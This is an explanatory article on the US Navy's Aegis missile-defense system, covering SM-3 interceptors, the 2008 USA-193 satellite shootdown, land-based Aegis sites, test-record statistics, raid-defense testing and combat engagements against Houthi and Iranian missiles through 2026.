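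For intercepts inside the atmosphere, the Navy could adapt a missile it already had. Engineers gave the SM-2 Block IV an infrared sensor and a new fuze, and in 1997 the modified missile destroyed a Lance missile over New Mexico. The Pentagon cancelled the program in 2001, but the Missile Defense Agency later modified 75 older Block IVs as a stopgap. The SM-6 is now replacing them.

An SM-2's fins can't steer it in space because there is no air to push against. The Navy built SM-3 by keeping the first two stages of the SM-2 Block IV and adding a third rocket stage and a kinetic warhead, a small guided vehicle that carries no explosive and destroys its target by hitting it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted sea-based defenses of this kind until the Bush administration withdrew from it, a decision it announced in December 2001.

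The radar also had to detect objects much farther away. An echo from 1,000 km takes three times as long to return as one from 324 km, the shorter of the published ranges for SPY-1, and detecting the same object at the longer distance takes about 90 times the energy. SPY-1 could do this only by using less of its time and energy to search for aircraft. The ships' military computers couldn't handle the extra processing, so engineers connected separate commercial ones.

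Because of these compromises, ships with the first software version, sent to the Pacific in 2004, could only track missiles. The next version could fire SM-3, but it severely weakened the ship's defense against aircraft and cruise missiles, so Aegis ships usually had to work in pairs. In April 2007 *Lake Erie* engaged a ballistic target and a simulated cruise missile in one test, and Baseline 9 later put both missions on the same computers.

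### An SM-3 intercept

1. **Detection.** Satellites usually detect the heat of the launch, and the ship's radar then searches the part of the sky where the missile should appear.
2. **Prediction.** After the motors burn out, gravity sets the path, so the computers can calculate where the missile will land and where an interceptor could meet it.
3. **Launch.** The booster lifts SM-3 out of its cell, and the second stage carries it through the upper atmosphere. The ship sends corrections by radio.
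4. **Ejection.** The third stage pushes the missile towards the meeting point in space. The nose cone comes off, and the kinetic warhead separates.
5. **Homing.** An infrared sensor looks for the warm target against the cold background of space. Small thrusters push the kinetic warhead sideways into the target's path.
6. **Collision.** The impact destroys both objects, and the ship and other sensors check what is left.

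In the CSIS discussion, Rear Admiral Druggan called the total error in such a sequence the error budget. It includes errors in the ship's own position, the radar beam, the interceptor's flight and the target's predicted position. If the prediction is off by 200 meters, for example, a kinetic warhead that finds the target 20 seconds before impact has to move sideways at an average of 10 meters per second to make up the difference.

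The versions of SM-3 differ mostly in these last steps. Block IA's sensor detects one infrared band, while Block IB's detects two, which helps it estimate an object's temperature and tell a warhead from debris. Block IIA, which the United States developed with Japan, is 21 inches wide instead of 13.5 for most of its length. It carries more propellant and a larger kinetic warhead, so it can defend a wider area.

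The satellite shot of 2008 gives a closing speed for calculating the energy of a hit. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put it at about 22,000 miles per hour, or 9,800 meters per second, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Gen. Cartwright from the Pentagon* (2008). With an assumed mass of 20 kg for the kinetic warhead,

energy = ½ × 20 × 9,800² ≈ 960 million joules

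That is about the energy of 230 kg of TNT, more than eleven times the kinetic warhead's weight, so an explosive charge would add little.

### Operation Burnt Frost

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, launched USA-193 on December 14, 2006, and soon lost contact with it. The satellite still had its full load of about 1,000 pounds (450 kg) of hydrazine, a toxic fuel. Day's *Burning Frost, the view from the ground* retells the account of Nicholas Johnson, NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris. Johnson raised the question of re-entry in early 2007, when the office asked him whether debris might have disabled the satellite. President Bush heard the options on January 8, 2008, and later approved an intercept.

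*Navy to Shoot Down Malfunctioning Satellite* (Garamone, 2008) gives the official case for the shot. The satellite weighed about 5,000 pounds, and in computer models 2,800 pounds of it reached the ground. Officials expected its tank of hydrazine fuel to survive, as a similar tank had when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up. The hydrazine could then spread over an area the size of two football fields and injure or kill people who breathed it. Officials admitted that the satellite was unlikely to fall on a populated area, but Cartwright argued that they would regret a miss less than not trying.

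The Navy modified three SM-3s and the ships' software. *Lake Erie* would fire, *Decatur* was the backup, and *Russell* stayed at Pearl Harbor in case either had a fault. A ship could choose a firing position that sent most of the debris over the ocean. The planners also waited for the shuttle *Atlantis* to land, which it did on the morning of February 20.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved the shot at about 1 p.m. Washington time that day, according to the Missile Defense Agency. *Lake Erie* fired one missile at 10:26 p.m. CelesTrak's *USA 193 Post-Shootdown Analysis* (2008) calculates that the satellite had risen above the ship's horizon 38.5 seconds earlier. The missile hit the satellite about three minutes after launch, at a height of 247 km. The satellite was moving at more than 17,000 miles per hour, fast enough to cover its own length of 4.6 meters in about 0.6 milliseconds.

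Lockheed Martin (2008) credited the cruiser's radar with detecting the satellite and the Aegis computers with calculating the shot. Cartwright put more emphasis on the network of sensors elsewhere. The ship's system and the network both contributed, but the satellite's orbit was also known days ahead, and no enemy would give that much warning.

Cartwright showed reporters images of a fireball and a vapor cloud, and said instruments had detected signs of hydrazine. He was 80 to 90 percent sure the missile had broken the tank. *Officials Declare Satellite Mission Successful* (American Forces Press Service, 2008) reports that on February 25 he said he was highly confident it had.

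### How long did the debris stay up?

Debris from the satellite stayed in orbit longer than officials forecast. According to a declassified note, the National Reconnaissance Office expected nearly all of it to burn up within two days and the rest within 40. CelesTrak lists 174 catalogued objects, some of which climbed as high as 2,689 km and passed within 5 km of working satellites. Close approaches to the International Space Station were also reported. According to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Debris Cloud Catalog*, the last piece came down on October 28, 2009, about twenty months after the shot.

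The low altitude still kept the debris from staying in orbit much longer. A collision can throw a fragment high, but the fragment's new orbit passes through roughly the height where the collision happened. At about 250 km, thin air slows the fragment on every pass. In January 2007, China had destroyed one of its own satellites at about 850 km, where there is far less air, and many of those fragments stayed in orbit for years.

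### Safety measure or weapon test?

Russia's defense ministry called the U.S. plan to shoot down the satellite a veiled anti-satellite test, and China also criticized it (Democracy Now!, *China & Russia Criticize U.S. Shoot Down of Spy Satellite*, 2008). In *The U.S. satellite shootdown* (2008), Podvig agreed that it was such a test and thought it would only increase distrust of the United States.

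The technical dispute is over whether the satellite's fuel tank would have survived re-entry. The physicist Yousaf Butt obtained a NASA study of the question and set out his objections in a Space Review article, *On the technical study of USA 193’s fuel tank reentry*. The study assumed that frozen hydrazine covered the whole inside of the tank and absorbed heat from the wall. But the tank was only 76 percent full, so Butt argued that the bare part would burn through at about 48 km and the air would then tear the tank apart. The skeptical blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) acknowledges that the study concluded the tank would survive, and a reply in The Space Review, *The physics of reentering fuel tanks*, also considers survival likely.

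Butt also objected that the study started the hydrazine too cold, at 214 kelvin, when about 260 was more realistic. But a rough check using the figures he quotes shows that the warmer start alone wouldn't have melted most of the fuel. The fuel absorbs 29.3 million joules during re-entry. Starting from 260 kelvin, it needs about 10.6 million to reach its melting point, and the rest would melt only about a tenth of it. Butt's point about the bare wall is stronger, because the tank could fail there while the fuel was still mostly frozen.

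Johnson said he never heard anyone in the classified meetings give a reason for the shot other than protecting people. He also thought the United States had no need to prove it could hit a satellite, because it had already done so from an F-15 fighter in 1985. Day replies that the Air Force had retired the weapon used in that test long before, and that Johnson wasn't part of the foreign policy discussions. Day suspects that some officials welcomed the message to China.

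Johnson's early warning makes it hard to believe that the hydrazine was a cover story invented at the last moment. The shot still showed that the Navy could turn a missile defense ship into an anti-satellite weapon in a couple of months. Cartwright called the software a one-time change and said technicians would remove it, but they could install it again. USA-193 was near the maximum altitude the SM-3 could reach in 2008, but the faster Block IIA can presumably go much higher.

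### Aegis on land

In 2009 the Obama administration dropped a plan for ten large interceptors in Europe and chose SM-3 instead, first on ships and then at land sites called Aegis Ashore. Romania and Poland each received a site that can hold up to 24 SM-3s. The stated purpose was to stop a limited attack from the Middle East.

Russia objected that the interceptors could weaken its nuclear deterrent. NATO replied that they were too few and in the wrong place. Forty-eight interceptors could do little against well over a thousand Russian warheads, and Russia's long-range missiles would fly towards America over the Arctic. The United States also cancelled Block IIB, a planned version meant to stop intercontinental missiles, in 2013. But Russia had some reason to worry about later improvements, because a Block IIA hit an intercontinental-class target in the 2020 test.

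Russia also objected to the launcher at the European sites. Ships use the same launcher, the Mark 41, to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned land-based missiles of that range. The United States replied that the sites lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. In August 2019, soon after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a land-based cruise missile from a Mark 41 in California. The test showed that a conversion was possible, but not that anyone had converted the European sites.

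Japan planned two land sites of its own, partly to relieve destroyer crews who spent long periods at sea watching for North Korean missiles. It cancelled them in 2020 because it couldn't guarantee, without a costly redesign, that the missiles' falling boosters would miss nearby communities. Japan chose to put the equipment on two large new ships instead, so the boosters would fall in the sea. The ships will need crews and time in port, which the land sites were partly meant to avoid.

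Guam's system has to defend against Chinese missiles from several directions, so it spreads radars and launchers across the island and combines Aegis equipment with the Army's Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense). In December 2024 it hit a medium-range target with a Block IIA interceptor.

| Place | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Romania | In service since 2016 |
| Poland | In service; NATO declared it ready in July 2024 |
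| Hawaii | Test site, although a US commander proposed in 2017 to use it for defense |
| Japan | No land sites; the two ships are due in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 |
| Guam | Still being built, with work planned into the 2030s |

### How good is the test record?

Before the satellite shot, Aegis had hit ballistic targets in 13 of 15 attempts, according to the Missile Defense Agency. By the end of 2018, the agency had counted 33 hits in 42 attempts for SM-3. The table also gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each success rate, treating all tests as alike.

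| Tests | Hits | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis before the satellite shot | 13 of 15 | 87% | 60–98% |
| SM-3 through 2018 | 33 of 42 | 79% | 63–90% |
| Block IIA through November 2020 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 22–96% |

One of the two Block IIA failures was the third-stage fault of January 2018. The other occurred in June 2017, when a sailor labeled the target as friendly, causing the interceptor to destroy itself.

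In 2010 the physicists George Lewis and Theodore Postol argued that in most of the early tests the interceptor had hit the rocket body instead of the warhead, so a real warhead might have kept going. The Missile Defense Agency rejected their analysis and said the intercepts had destroyed the targets.

Decoys are a more basic problem. In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, and from far away both are points of infrared light. The two-band sensor may help, because a balloon usually cools faster. But an enemy could put a heater in the balloon or hide the warhead inside a balloon. The public record doesn't include enough detail about the decoys to show how SM-3 would perform against a determined attempt to fool it.

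Test crews also know roughly when and where a target will appear, and range safety rules limit what the target can do. These conditions make sense for a first trial of an expensive missile, but they make the 79 percent figure better evidence of how well the interceptor works than of how a crew would perform if surprised at night.

### Firing at Iran's missiles

The Navy first fired the SM-3 in combat on April 13, 2024, when Iran launched more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel along with drones and cruise missiles. The destroyers *Arleigh Burke* and *Carney* fired between four and seven SM-3s from the eastern Mediterranean, and American officials credited them with shooting down at least four ballistic missiles. On October 1, Iran fired nearly 200 more, and *Bulkeley* and *Cole* launched about a dozen interceptors. The Pentagon didn't confirm how many hit.

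SM-3 use then increased sharply. Military Times' *'Race of attrition'* (2026) cites CSIS figures of 80 SM-3s used during the twelve-day war in June 2025 and 414 in stock that December. At the June rate, that stock would last about two months.

The next war began on February 28, 2026. It paused with a ceasefire on April 8, as Business Today's *US fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel* reports, but exchanges of fire later resumed. The published counts of Navy missiles differ widely:

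| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | SM-3 and SM-6 fired from the eastern Mediterranean to defend Israel | More than 100 |
| Wall Street Journal | All Standard Missiles fired at Iranian missiles and drones by mid-July | 150 |
| Small Wars Journal | SM-6 alone | 190–370 |

Ynet's *US shoulders much of Israel’s missile defense in Iran war* relays the Post's figure, and Outlook India's *Iran Missile Attack* relays the Wall Street Journal's. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* also cites a press count of about 150. Small Wars Journal's estimate for SM-6 use alone exceeds that total, so either the officials left out some firings or the estimate is too high.

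In *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*, Oliverio (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States has used between half and two-thirds of certain interceptors since June 2025, covering Patriot, THAAD, SM-3 and SM-6. On the officials' count, the share of SM-3s used is below that range. Even if all 150 Standard Missiles had been SM-3s, adding the 80 from 2025 would make 230, or 47 percent of the 494 that the CSIS figures imply, and some of the 150 were SM-6s.

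SM-3's results are even harder to establish than its use. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, claimed that US forces had intercepted more than 1,700 ballistic missiles and attack drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. That total combines easy targets with hard ones and covers every American weapon, so it can't be used to work out how often SM-3 hits.

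Iran has also been varying its missiles, trajectories and warheads. In one September attack on Jordan, American forces on land fired 60 to 70 Patriots and more than a dozen THAAD interceptors at about 20 missiles, or roughly four for each. No SM-3s appear in that account, but ships would use up their interceptors just as quickly if Iran's new tactics forced them to fire four at each missile.

The budget office expects rebuilding stocks to take at least five years, even with higher production. For several years the Pentagon had bought only about a dozen Block IIAs a year, and in its 2025 budget it proposed to stop buying Block IB. Raytheon, which makes the Standard Missiles, announced agreements in February 2026 to build more of both versions and to raise SM-6 output above 500 a year. New factory capacity takes time to build, so these agreements will add little to the stocks available in 2026.

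### What do people decide?

Gates approved the satellite shot more than nine hours before the ship fired. Against the 1,000-km missile in the earlier example, there is no time to ask Washington. That missile drops below 100 km about 400 seconds after its launch. If the SM-3 needs 170 seconds to reach it, as in the satellite shot, the ship has to fire within 230 seconds of the missile's launch. If the ship gets a good track after 120 seconds, the crew has 110 seconds left to fire.

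A second attempt after a miss would come too late. The first interceptor would arrive at 290 seconds, and one fired ten seconds after it missed would arrive at 470, after the missile had landed. In this example the ship has to fire two at once to have two chances, which is one reason interceptor stocks fall so fast.

Senior commanders therefore make most of the decisions beforehand, including which places to defend, what counts as a hostile launch, which ship covers which area and who may order the shot. The computers predict where each missile will land, and the crew can ignore one that is heading for empty desert. That choice becomes more important as interceptor stocks shrink. Military Times reports that before American forces ran out, they would have to stop trying to intercept everything.

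Public accounts don't establish which firing mode crews use for SM-3. Crews have less reason to use automatic fire in Auto-Special against a ballistic missile than against a sea-skimmer, because approving ten shots at four seconds each takes only 40 of the 110 seconds. Identification is also easier in one respect, since no airliner flies 200 km above the earth, although the sailor's mistake in 2017 shows that a wrong label can still make an engagement fail.

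Once the kinetic warhead separates, its own computer selects the object to hit. If several warm objects are ahead, the crew can't point out the right one, so success depends on software that engineers wrote years earlier and on what they expected an enemy's warhead to look like.

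## How well has Aegis been tested against large raids?

The public evidence that Aegis can stop a massed raid is thin. In a 1984 trial off Puerto Rico, four drones attacked USS *Ticonderoga* and two simulated ships at the same time, and one drone got through. Pentagon testers wrote in 2014, 2018 and 2025 that they lacked the data or simulation to judge how the system would perform against larger attacks.

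### The dispute over *Ticonderoga*

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (February 1983) that the Navy had not adequately tested Aegis before commissioning the CG-47 that January. The Defense Department acknowledged that certain threats would remain untested at commissioning. One obstacle was the lack of a suitable target, so GAO urged the department to develop a modified one if the Navy's review showed that it would be suitable.

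The main sea tests took place in April and September 1983. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office set up that November to oversee tests under realistic conditions, covered them in its *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*. The report says the crew carried out numerous simulated engagements against live aircraft and simulated targets, but it doesn't give the results.

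The available scores come from Forecast International, a defense market-research firm, not from an official test report. The firm says *Ticonderoga* hit only 6 of 18 targets in an early trial and blames poor crew training. It doesn't date the trial, which was most likely part of the 1983 sea tests. The Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral James Watkins, also acknowledged software failures in April, so training may not fully explain the result.

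In the summer of 1983 Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican, alleged that Aegis had failed its operational evaluation. Senator Gary Hart asked whether the country's testing and reporting system was "fundamentally dishonest". After the September tests, Navy Secretary John Lehman wrote to Smith that Aegis was "the most carefully tested combat system ever built". That claim was about the amount of testing and didn't cover how many targets the ship had hit. In February 1984, Lehman admitted to reporters that the missile kills had not been very impressive.

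Critics also complained that the tests were too easy, and the official record supports them about the targets. DOT&E says the ship faced targets the Navy had in stock, which "did not fully represent the spectrum of actual threats". A supersonic low-altitude target was still in development. The largest target available was a converted Phantom fighter, which couldn't represent a bomber. The problem extended well beyond Aegis. GAO's *Better Management of Threat Simulators and Aerial Targets Is Crucial* (1983) warned that the services would deploy important weapons without fully demonstrating them, because targets and simulators had fallen behind the enemy's weapons.

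Lehman then ordered what he called a fully challenging series of tests, which the Navy held near Puerto Rico in late April 1984. According to Forecast International, the tests lasted eight days and cost $30 million, and *Ticonderoga* destroyed 10 of 11 drones with SM-2 missiles. In one attack by four drones, two headed for the cruiser, one for an imaginary battleship 17 miles away and one for an imaginary oiler nine miles away. The cruiser did not detect the drone aimed at the oiler, which was launched from 70,000 feet. Navy officials said this drone had crossed the beams of several jammers and that there was heavy chaff.

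| Trial | Targets hit | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial, undated | 6 of 18 | 33% | 13–59% |
| April 1984 | 10 of 11 | 91% | 59–99.8% |

If the chance of a hit had been the same in both trials, luck alone would produce an improvement this large only about three times in a thousand. Something had probably changed, but the scores don't show whether it was the crew, the software or the difficulty of the targets. The Navy treated the second result as an answer to its critics, and it was a reasonable answer to the charge that Aegis couldn't hit targets. But a group of four drones is a small raid, and one of them still got through.

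The ship's first deployment, off Lebanon, didn't settle the matter either. Lehman said the ship had performed splendidly, but an officer later wrote that its radar never detected a light plane that approached it near Beirut's harbor.

### Why nobody fires a full raid at a crewed ship

A drone that realistically simulates an attack flies straight at the ship, and its pieces can still hit the ship after an interceptor destroys it. If the drone is flying at 300 meters per second and breaks up one kilometer from the ship, fragments that kept their speed would arrive in a little over three seconds. Testers can reduce the danger by aiming the drone to one side or making it turn away early. But the test then leaves out the last few kilometers of the attack, where the ship would use its short-range missiles, decoys and Phalanx guns.

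Safety precautions can also fail. In November 2013 a BQM-74E, a jet-powered drone that imitates an anti-ship cruise missile, struck the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* during a trial of new Aegis software. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization* reports that repairs delayed the cruiser's operational testing from the summer of 2014 to early 2015. The report doesn't give the cause of the accident or explain why the ship failed to stop the drone.

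The collision is weak evidence about how *Chancellorsville* would have done in combat, where nobody would assume that an incoming missile was going to turn. In a test, a crew that expects a drone to turn away has a good reason to hold its fire, and it may have the Fire Inhibit Switch on red. If a drone flying at 250 meters per second should turn 2 km from the ship and doesn't, the crew has eight seconds to realize that the test has gone wrong, turn the key and fire. The collision is much better evidence that it is dangerous to send twenty drones at a ship with several hundred people aboard.

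Large raids are also difficult to stage. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Staged a War, but the 'Enemy' Was Left Sitting* reports that the Navy planned to fire two old Talos missiles, by then useful only as targets, at the Aegis cruiser *Antietam*, but the launch failed. Some of the ship's officers said these targets sometimes barely got off the ground. If each target has a 90 percent chance of flying as planned, all twenty in a raid would do so only 12 percent of the time.

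DOT&E's 2018 report says that USS *Mobile Bay* intercepted every drone in a raid simulating subsonic missiles off California that year, but the raid differed so much from the plan that the test missed its objectives. Another event was meant to combine small boats, a missile raid and a drone aircraft, but range problems and the ship's schedule reduced it to a shot at the drone aircraft.

As in the ballistic missile tests, crews have more preparation than they would have in a surprise attack. McCloskey (1986) describes one exercise in which the men spent five days simulating firings on live targets to learn the procedures before the real shots.

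### From single shots to a whole raid

The Navy sets a self-defense requirement called the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that a ship defeats every missile in a specified raid. If even one missile gets through, the defense counts as a failure. The measure is demanding but sensible, because a single hit can disable a ship.

Live firings alone could hardly establish it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a ship defeats an entire raid at least 80 percent of the time, testers would need 14 raids in a row without a leaker. With 20 missiles in each, that would take 280 targets. Evaluators therefore combine three sources of evidence:

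1. **Live shots from crewed ships** show how the radar, the computers and the interceptors perform at a safe distance.
2. **An unmanned test ship** carries the same defenses but sails by remote control, so testers can aim targets straight at it and use every weapon down to the last one.
3. **A computer simulation** of the ship and its attackers runs the same raid many times with different weather, timing and luck. If no missile gets through in 800 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 80 percent.

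Engineers check the simulation by comparing its predictions with the results of live shots. If they match well enough, the Navy accredits the simulation, which means formally accepting it for a particular use. Testers can then use it to simulate raids that would be too dangerous to stage live.

Bath's formula for stopping a whole raid is very sensitive to small errors in the chance of stopping each missile. If a ship stops each of 20 missiles independently with a probability of 0.95, the formula gives

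0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A ship that stops 95 percent of missiles would therefore let at least one through in almost two raids out of three.

| Chance of stopping each missile | All of 4 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

If the true chance of stopping each missile is 93 percent when the simulation assumes 95, the chance of stopping all 20 is 23 percent instead of 36. Such a difference would be hard to detect in live tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the chance per missile is at least 99 percent would take 299 successes without a miss. The plausible range from the 1984 trial is 59 to 99.8 percent per missile, which puts the chance of stopping all 20 anywhere between practically zero and about 95 percent.

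The independence assumption can also make the estimated chance of stopping every missile in a raid too low or too high. Weather, a software fault, a new kind of jamming and the crew's alertness can each affect a whole raid at once. These shared causes concentrate the leakers in a few raids, so more raids have none. Overload has the opposite effect, because each extra missile leaves less time, radar energy and illumination for the others.

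The next table gives invented examples, all with 20 missiles:

| Assumption | Average leakers per raid | Chance of stopping all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each missile stopped 95% of the time, independently | 1 | 36% |
| 100% stopped in good conditions and 90% in bad, each half the time | 1 | 56% |
| Perfect defense in 19 raids out of 20, complete failure in the other | 1 | 95% |
| First eight missiles stopped 95% of the time, the other twelve 70% because the ship is overloaded | 4 | 1% |

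The first three defenses would look the same if testers measured only the average number of missiles that get through. The third is by far the most likely to stop every missile, but when it fails, all twenty get through, so a captain might reasonably prefer the second.

The last row is the most worrying for Aegis, because a test against one missile at a time would show the 95 percent but not the 70 percent. In the earlier example, a cruiser had time for only eight illuminated intercepts against supersonic sea-skimmers, so a ninth missile would face a weaker defense than the first. To include this effect in a simulation, engineers have to know how the radar, the launcher and the crew behave under that load. They also have to decide which firing mode the simulated crew uses. Crews prepare Auto-Special for saturation raids, but DOT&E's reports for 2014, 2018 and 2025 don't mention firing modes.

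### What the Pentagon's testers have found

In 2014 DOT&E said it couldn't assess the raid requirement for the Aegis version then entering service, because the Navy had no adequate simulation of the whole combat system and no unmanned test ship equipped with Aegis. DOT&E also considered the ship necessary for checking the simulated close-in fight against real events, and it asked the Navy to pay for one.

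The same report noted limits to that year's successes in firing on remote data. The three shots by USS *John Paul Jones* showed a basic capability, but the conditions were not operationally realistic and the targets did not represent modern threats.

Four years later, DOT&E still reported that the Navy "must provide" an accredited simulation before anyone could adequately assess the raid requirement for the newest destroyers (Flight III). Tests against single subsonic missiles and single supersonic missiles diving from high altitude produced results consistent with earlier tests, and harder tests would follow. Only one live firing supported the claim that a destroyer could defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles together. Testing of cruisers with the oldest radar was not sufficient to demonstrate effective air defense before they deployed.

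Cyber tests were disrupted more than the firings. They matter for raids because an attacker who can disrupt the ship's computers at the right moment would cause the complete failure in the third row of the table. In 2014 testers found significant problems in the cruiser software that posed a risk to the 2015 deployment. The details are classified. DOT&E was still concerned after a further report in July 2015. The Navy then cancelled the cyber test of the destroyer version, planning to cover it when testing the next version. It postponed the September 2018 test of a newer cruiser version when Hurricane Florence forced an evacuation. DOT&E warned that those cruisers might deploy with no cyber test of their software.

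DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* report for fiscal year 2025 finds too little data to judge the operational effectiveness or cyberattack resistance of either Baseline 9 as a series or the newer Baseline 10. DOT&E did assess the effectiveness of one recent Baseline 9 version in March 2025, but the result is classified, so testers may have findings that the public record lacks.

The report is blunter about reliability, calling that recent version "not currently operationally suitable" because it breaks down too often and isn't available enough. Testing of the wider series continues to show hardware and software problems in the displays and the SPY-1 radar. These faults matter in a raid because losing the radar for five minutes during an attack could be fatal. In March 2025, tracking exercises by the cruiser *Chosin*, some with the destroyer *Mustin* over CEC, also revealed performance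 problems in both Aegis and the network. Mechanical and electrical trouble aboard *Chosin* then cut the test period short.

The simulation is also late. In 2018 the Navy expected to use it to evaluate Flight III destroyers in fiscal year 2023. The Navy now expects to accredit the simulation in fiscal 2028, about five years after accepting the first of those ships. The 2025 report doesn't mention an unmanned ship with Aegis, so it is unclear what the Navy will use to check the last few kilometers of a simulated attack.

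Faster software updates will make this harder. Lockheed Martin has announced that it plans to deliver four more versions between its May 2026 release and the end of fiscal 2028. Most changes may have no effect on air defense, and some will fix faults that testers found. But for each version, someone will have to decide which earlier test results still apply.

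## How have Aegis ships done in combat since 2023?

US officials have reported no hits on American warships in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi movement began firing missiles and drones in October 2023. They also reported no hits when Iran attacked destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz in May 2026. The ships did well, but they mostly faced one or two weapons at a time, and the Navy has published little about how close those weapons came.

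### Ten hours aboard *Carney*

On October 19, 2023, the destroyer USS *Carney* fired missiles and its five-inch gun in combat in the Red Sea. According to the U.S. Navy, the ship shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in ten hours, the most intense combat for a U.S. Navy warship since the Second World War.

The first official count was lower. *US Navy intercepts cruise missiles launched from Yemen* (Binnie) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who counted three cruise missiles and "several drones" that day. Two days later, *Navy destroyer shot down missiles, drones over nine hours* (Slayton, 2023) described a longer and more complex fight. All these figures come from American officials, so the later ones are corrections, not independent confirmation.

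The 19 targets came over ten hours, an average of one every 32 minutes. Some probably came in groups, but the Navy hasn't released the times, the ranges or the number of missiles *Carney* fired. The Pentagon indicated that the Houthis might have cruise missiles able to reach Israel. If the four cruise missiles were heading past the ship to a target on land, a miss would have endangered people there rather than the ship.

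### The first anti-ship ballistic missiles

On December 26, 2023, the destroyer *Laboon* and fighters from the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* shot down 12 drones, two land-attack missiles and three anti-ship ballistic missiles, which dive on a ship from high altitude. According to officials cited in Fox News' *Navy shoots down ballistic missiles launched by Iran-backed Houthis in Red Sea*, these were the Navy's first combat shootdowns of anti-ship ballistic missiles. US Central Command credited the ship and the jets together, but *Laboon* probably shot down the ballistic missiles, because fighters' weapons are poorly suited to that.

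A month later, on January 26, the Houthis fired an anti-ship ballistic missile toward the destroyer USS *Carney* in the Gulf of Aden. CENTCOM's *Houthis Fire Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Toward USS Carney (DDG 64)* (2024) reports that *Carney* shot it down, with no injuries or damage. An unnamed official said *Carney* also used an SM-6 against an anti-ship ballistic missile in the Gulf, which TWZ's *Navy's SM-6 Missile Used In Combat* describes as the first known use of the SM-6 in combat.

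On a CBS *60 Minutes* program in February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's deputy commander, said the Houthi missiles travel at about 3,000 miles per hour (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). On the same program, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer *Mason*, said he could see them one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports a similar figure of 9 to 20 seconds from *Carney*'s captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson.

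At that speed, a missile one minute away is about 80 km from the ship. Suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 meters per second and both fly straight. If the captain decides in 15 seconds, the first intercept comes about 26 km from the ship. After a miss and ten seconds to check the result, a second interceptor can still meet the missile about 5 km away. If the captain takes 30 seconds, like the cautious officer in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the second attempt comes less than 2 km from the ship, probably too late to help.

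The simulation left out some of what a crew has to do in those seconds. Robertson said the crew had to work out whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and then make sure nobody was on deck. *Mason*'s crew learned to clear the decks early and made it a standing rule, according to a USNI News report reposted by Logtool.

### One mile from *Gravely*

CENTCOM (2024) announced that at about 11:30 p.m. on January 30 the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and that the destroyer *Gravely* shot it down without damage. CENTCOM didn't mention that the missile came within about a mile of the ship, or that *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun. CNN reported both details the next day, and a defense official confirmed them in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

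*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of one type of Houthi cruise missile at around 1,100 km per hour. A missile that fast covers the last nautical mile in six seconds. *Gravely*'s Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second, so it had time to fire a few hundred. Officials told CNN that destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. At eight miles, *Gravely* would have had 42 seconds before impact.

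The official wouldn't explain why the ship's longer-range weapons hadn't stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested that it may have flown too low for the radar to detect it early. That probably isn't the full explanation, because in the earlier examples the radar detects a subsonic sea-skimmer 25.7 km away, and even a crew in Manual has time for two attempts. Clutter may also have hidden the missile, the crew may have been slow to identify it, or earlier shots may have missed. Van Tol suggested that the five-inch gun may have fired and missed, and noted that nobody had said whether *Gravely* was carrying the shorter-range ESSM.

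| Engagement | Range | Warning | Weapon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carney*, October 19, 2023 | Not published | Not published | Missiles and five-inch gun | 15 drones and 4 cruise missiles shot down |
| *Laboon* and fighters, December 26, 2023 | Not published | Probably one to two minutes for the ballistic missiles | Not published | 3 ballistic missiles, 12 drones and 2 land-attack missiles shot down |
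| *Carney*, January 26, 2024 | Not published | Probably one to two minutes | Not published | 1 ballistic missile shot down |
| *Gravely*, January 30, 2024 | About one mile | Five or six seconds left at the intercept | Phalanx | 1 cruise missile shot down |

### Adding up the campaign

In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the commander of the Navy's surface forces, gave the first breakdown of what the ships had fired in 15 months. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* lists the figures:

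| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| SM-2 | 120 |
| SM-6 | 80 |
| ESSM and SM-3 together | 20 |
| Five-inch shells | 160 |
| Houthi drones and missiles engaged by ships, aircraft and submarines | More than 400 |

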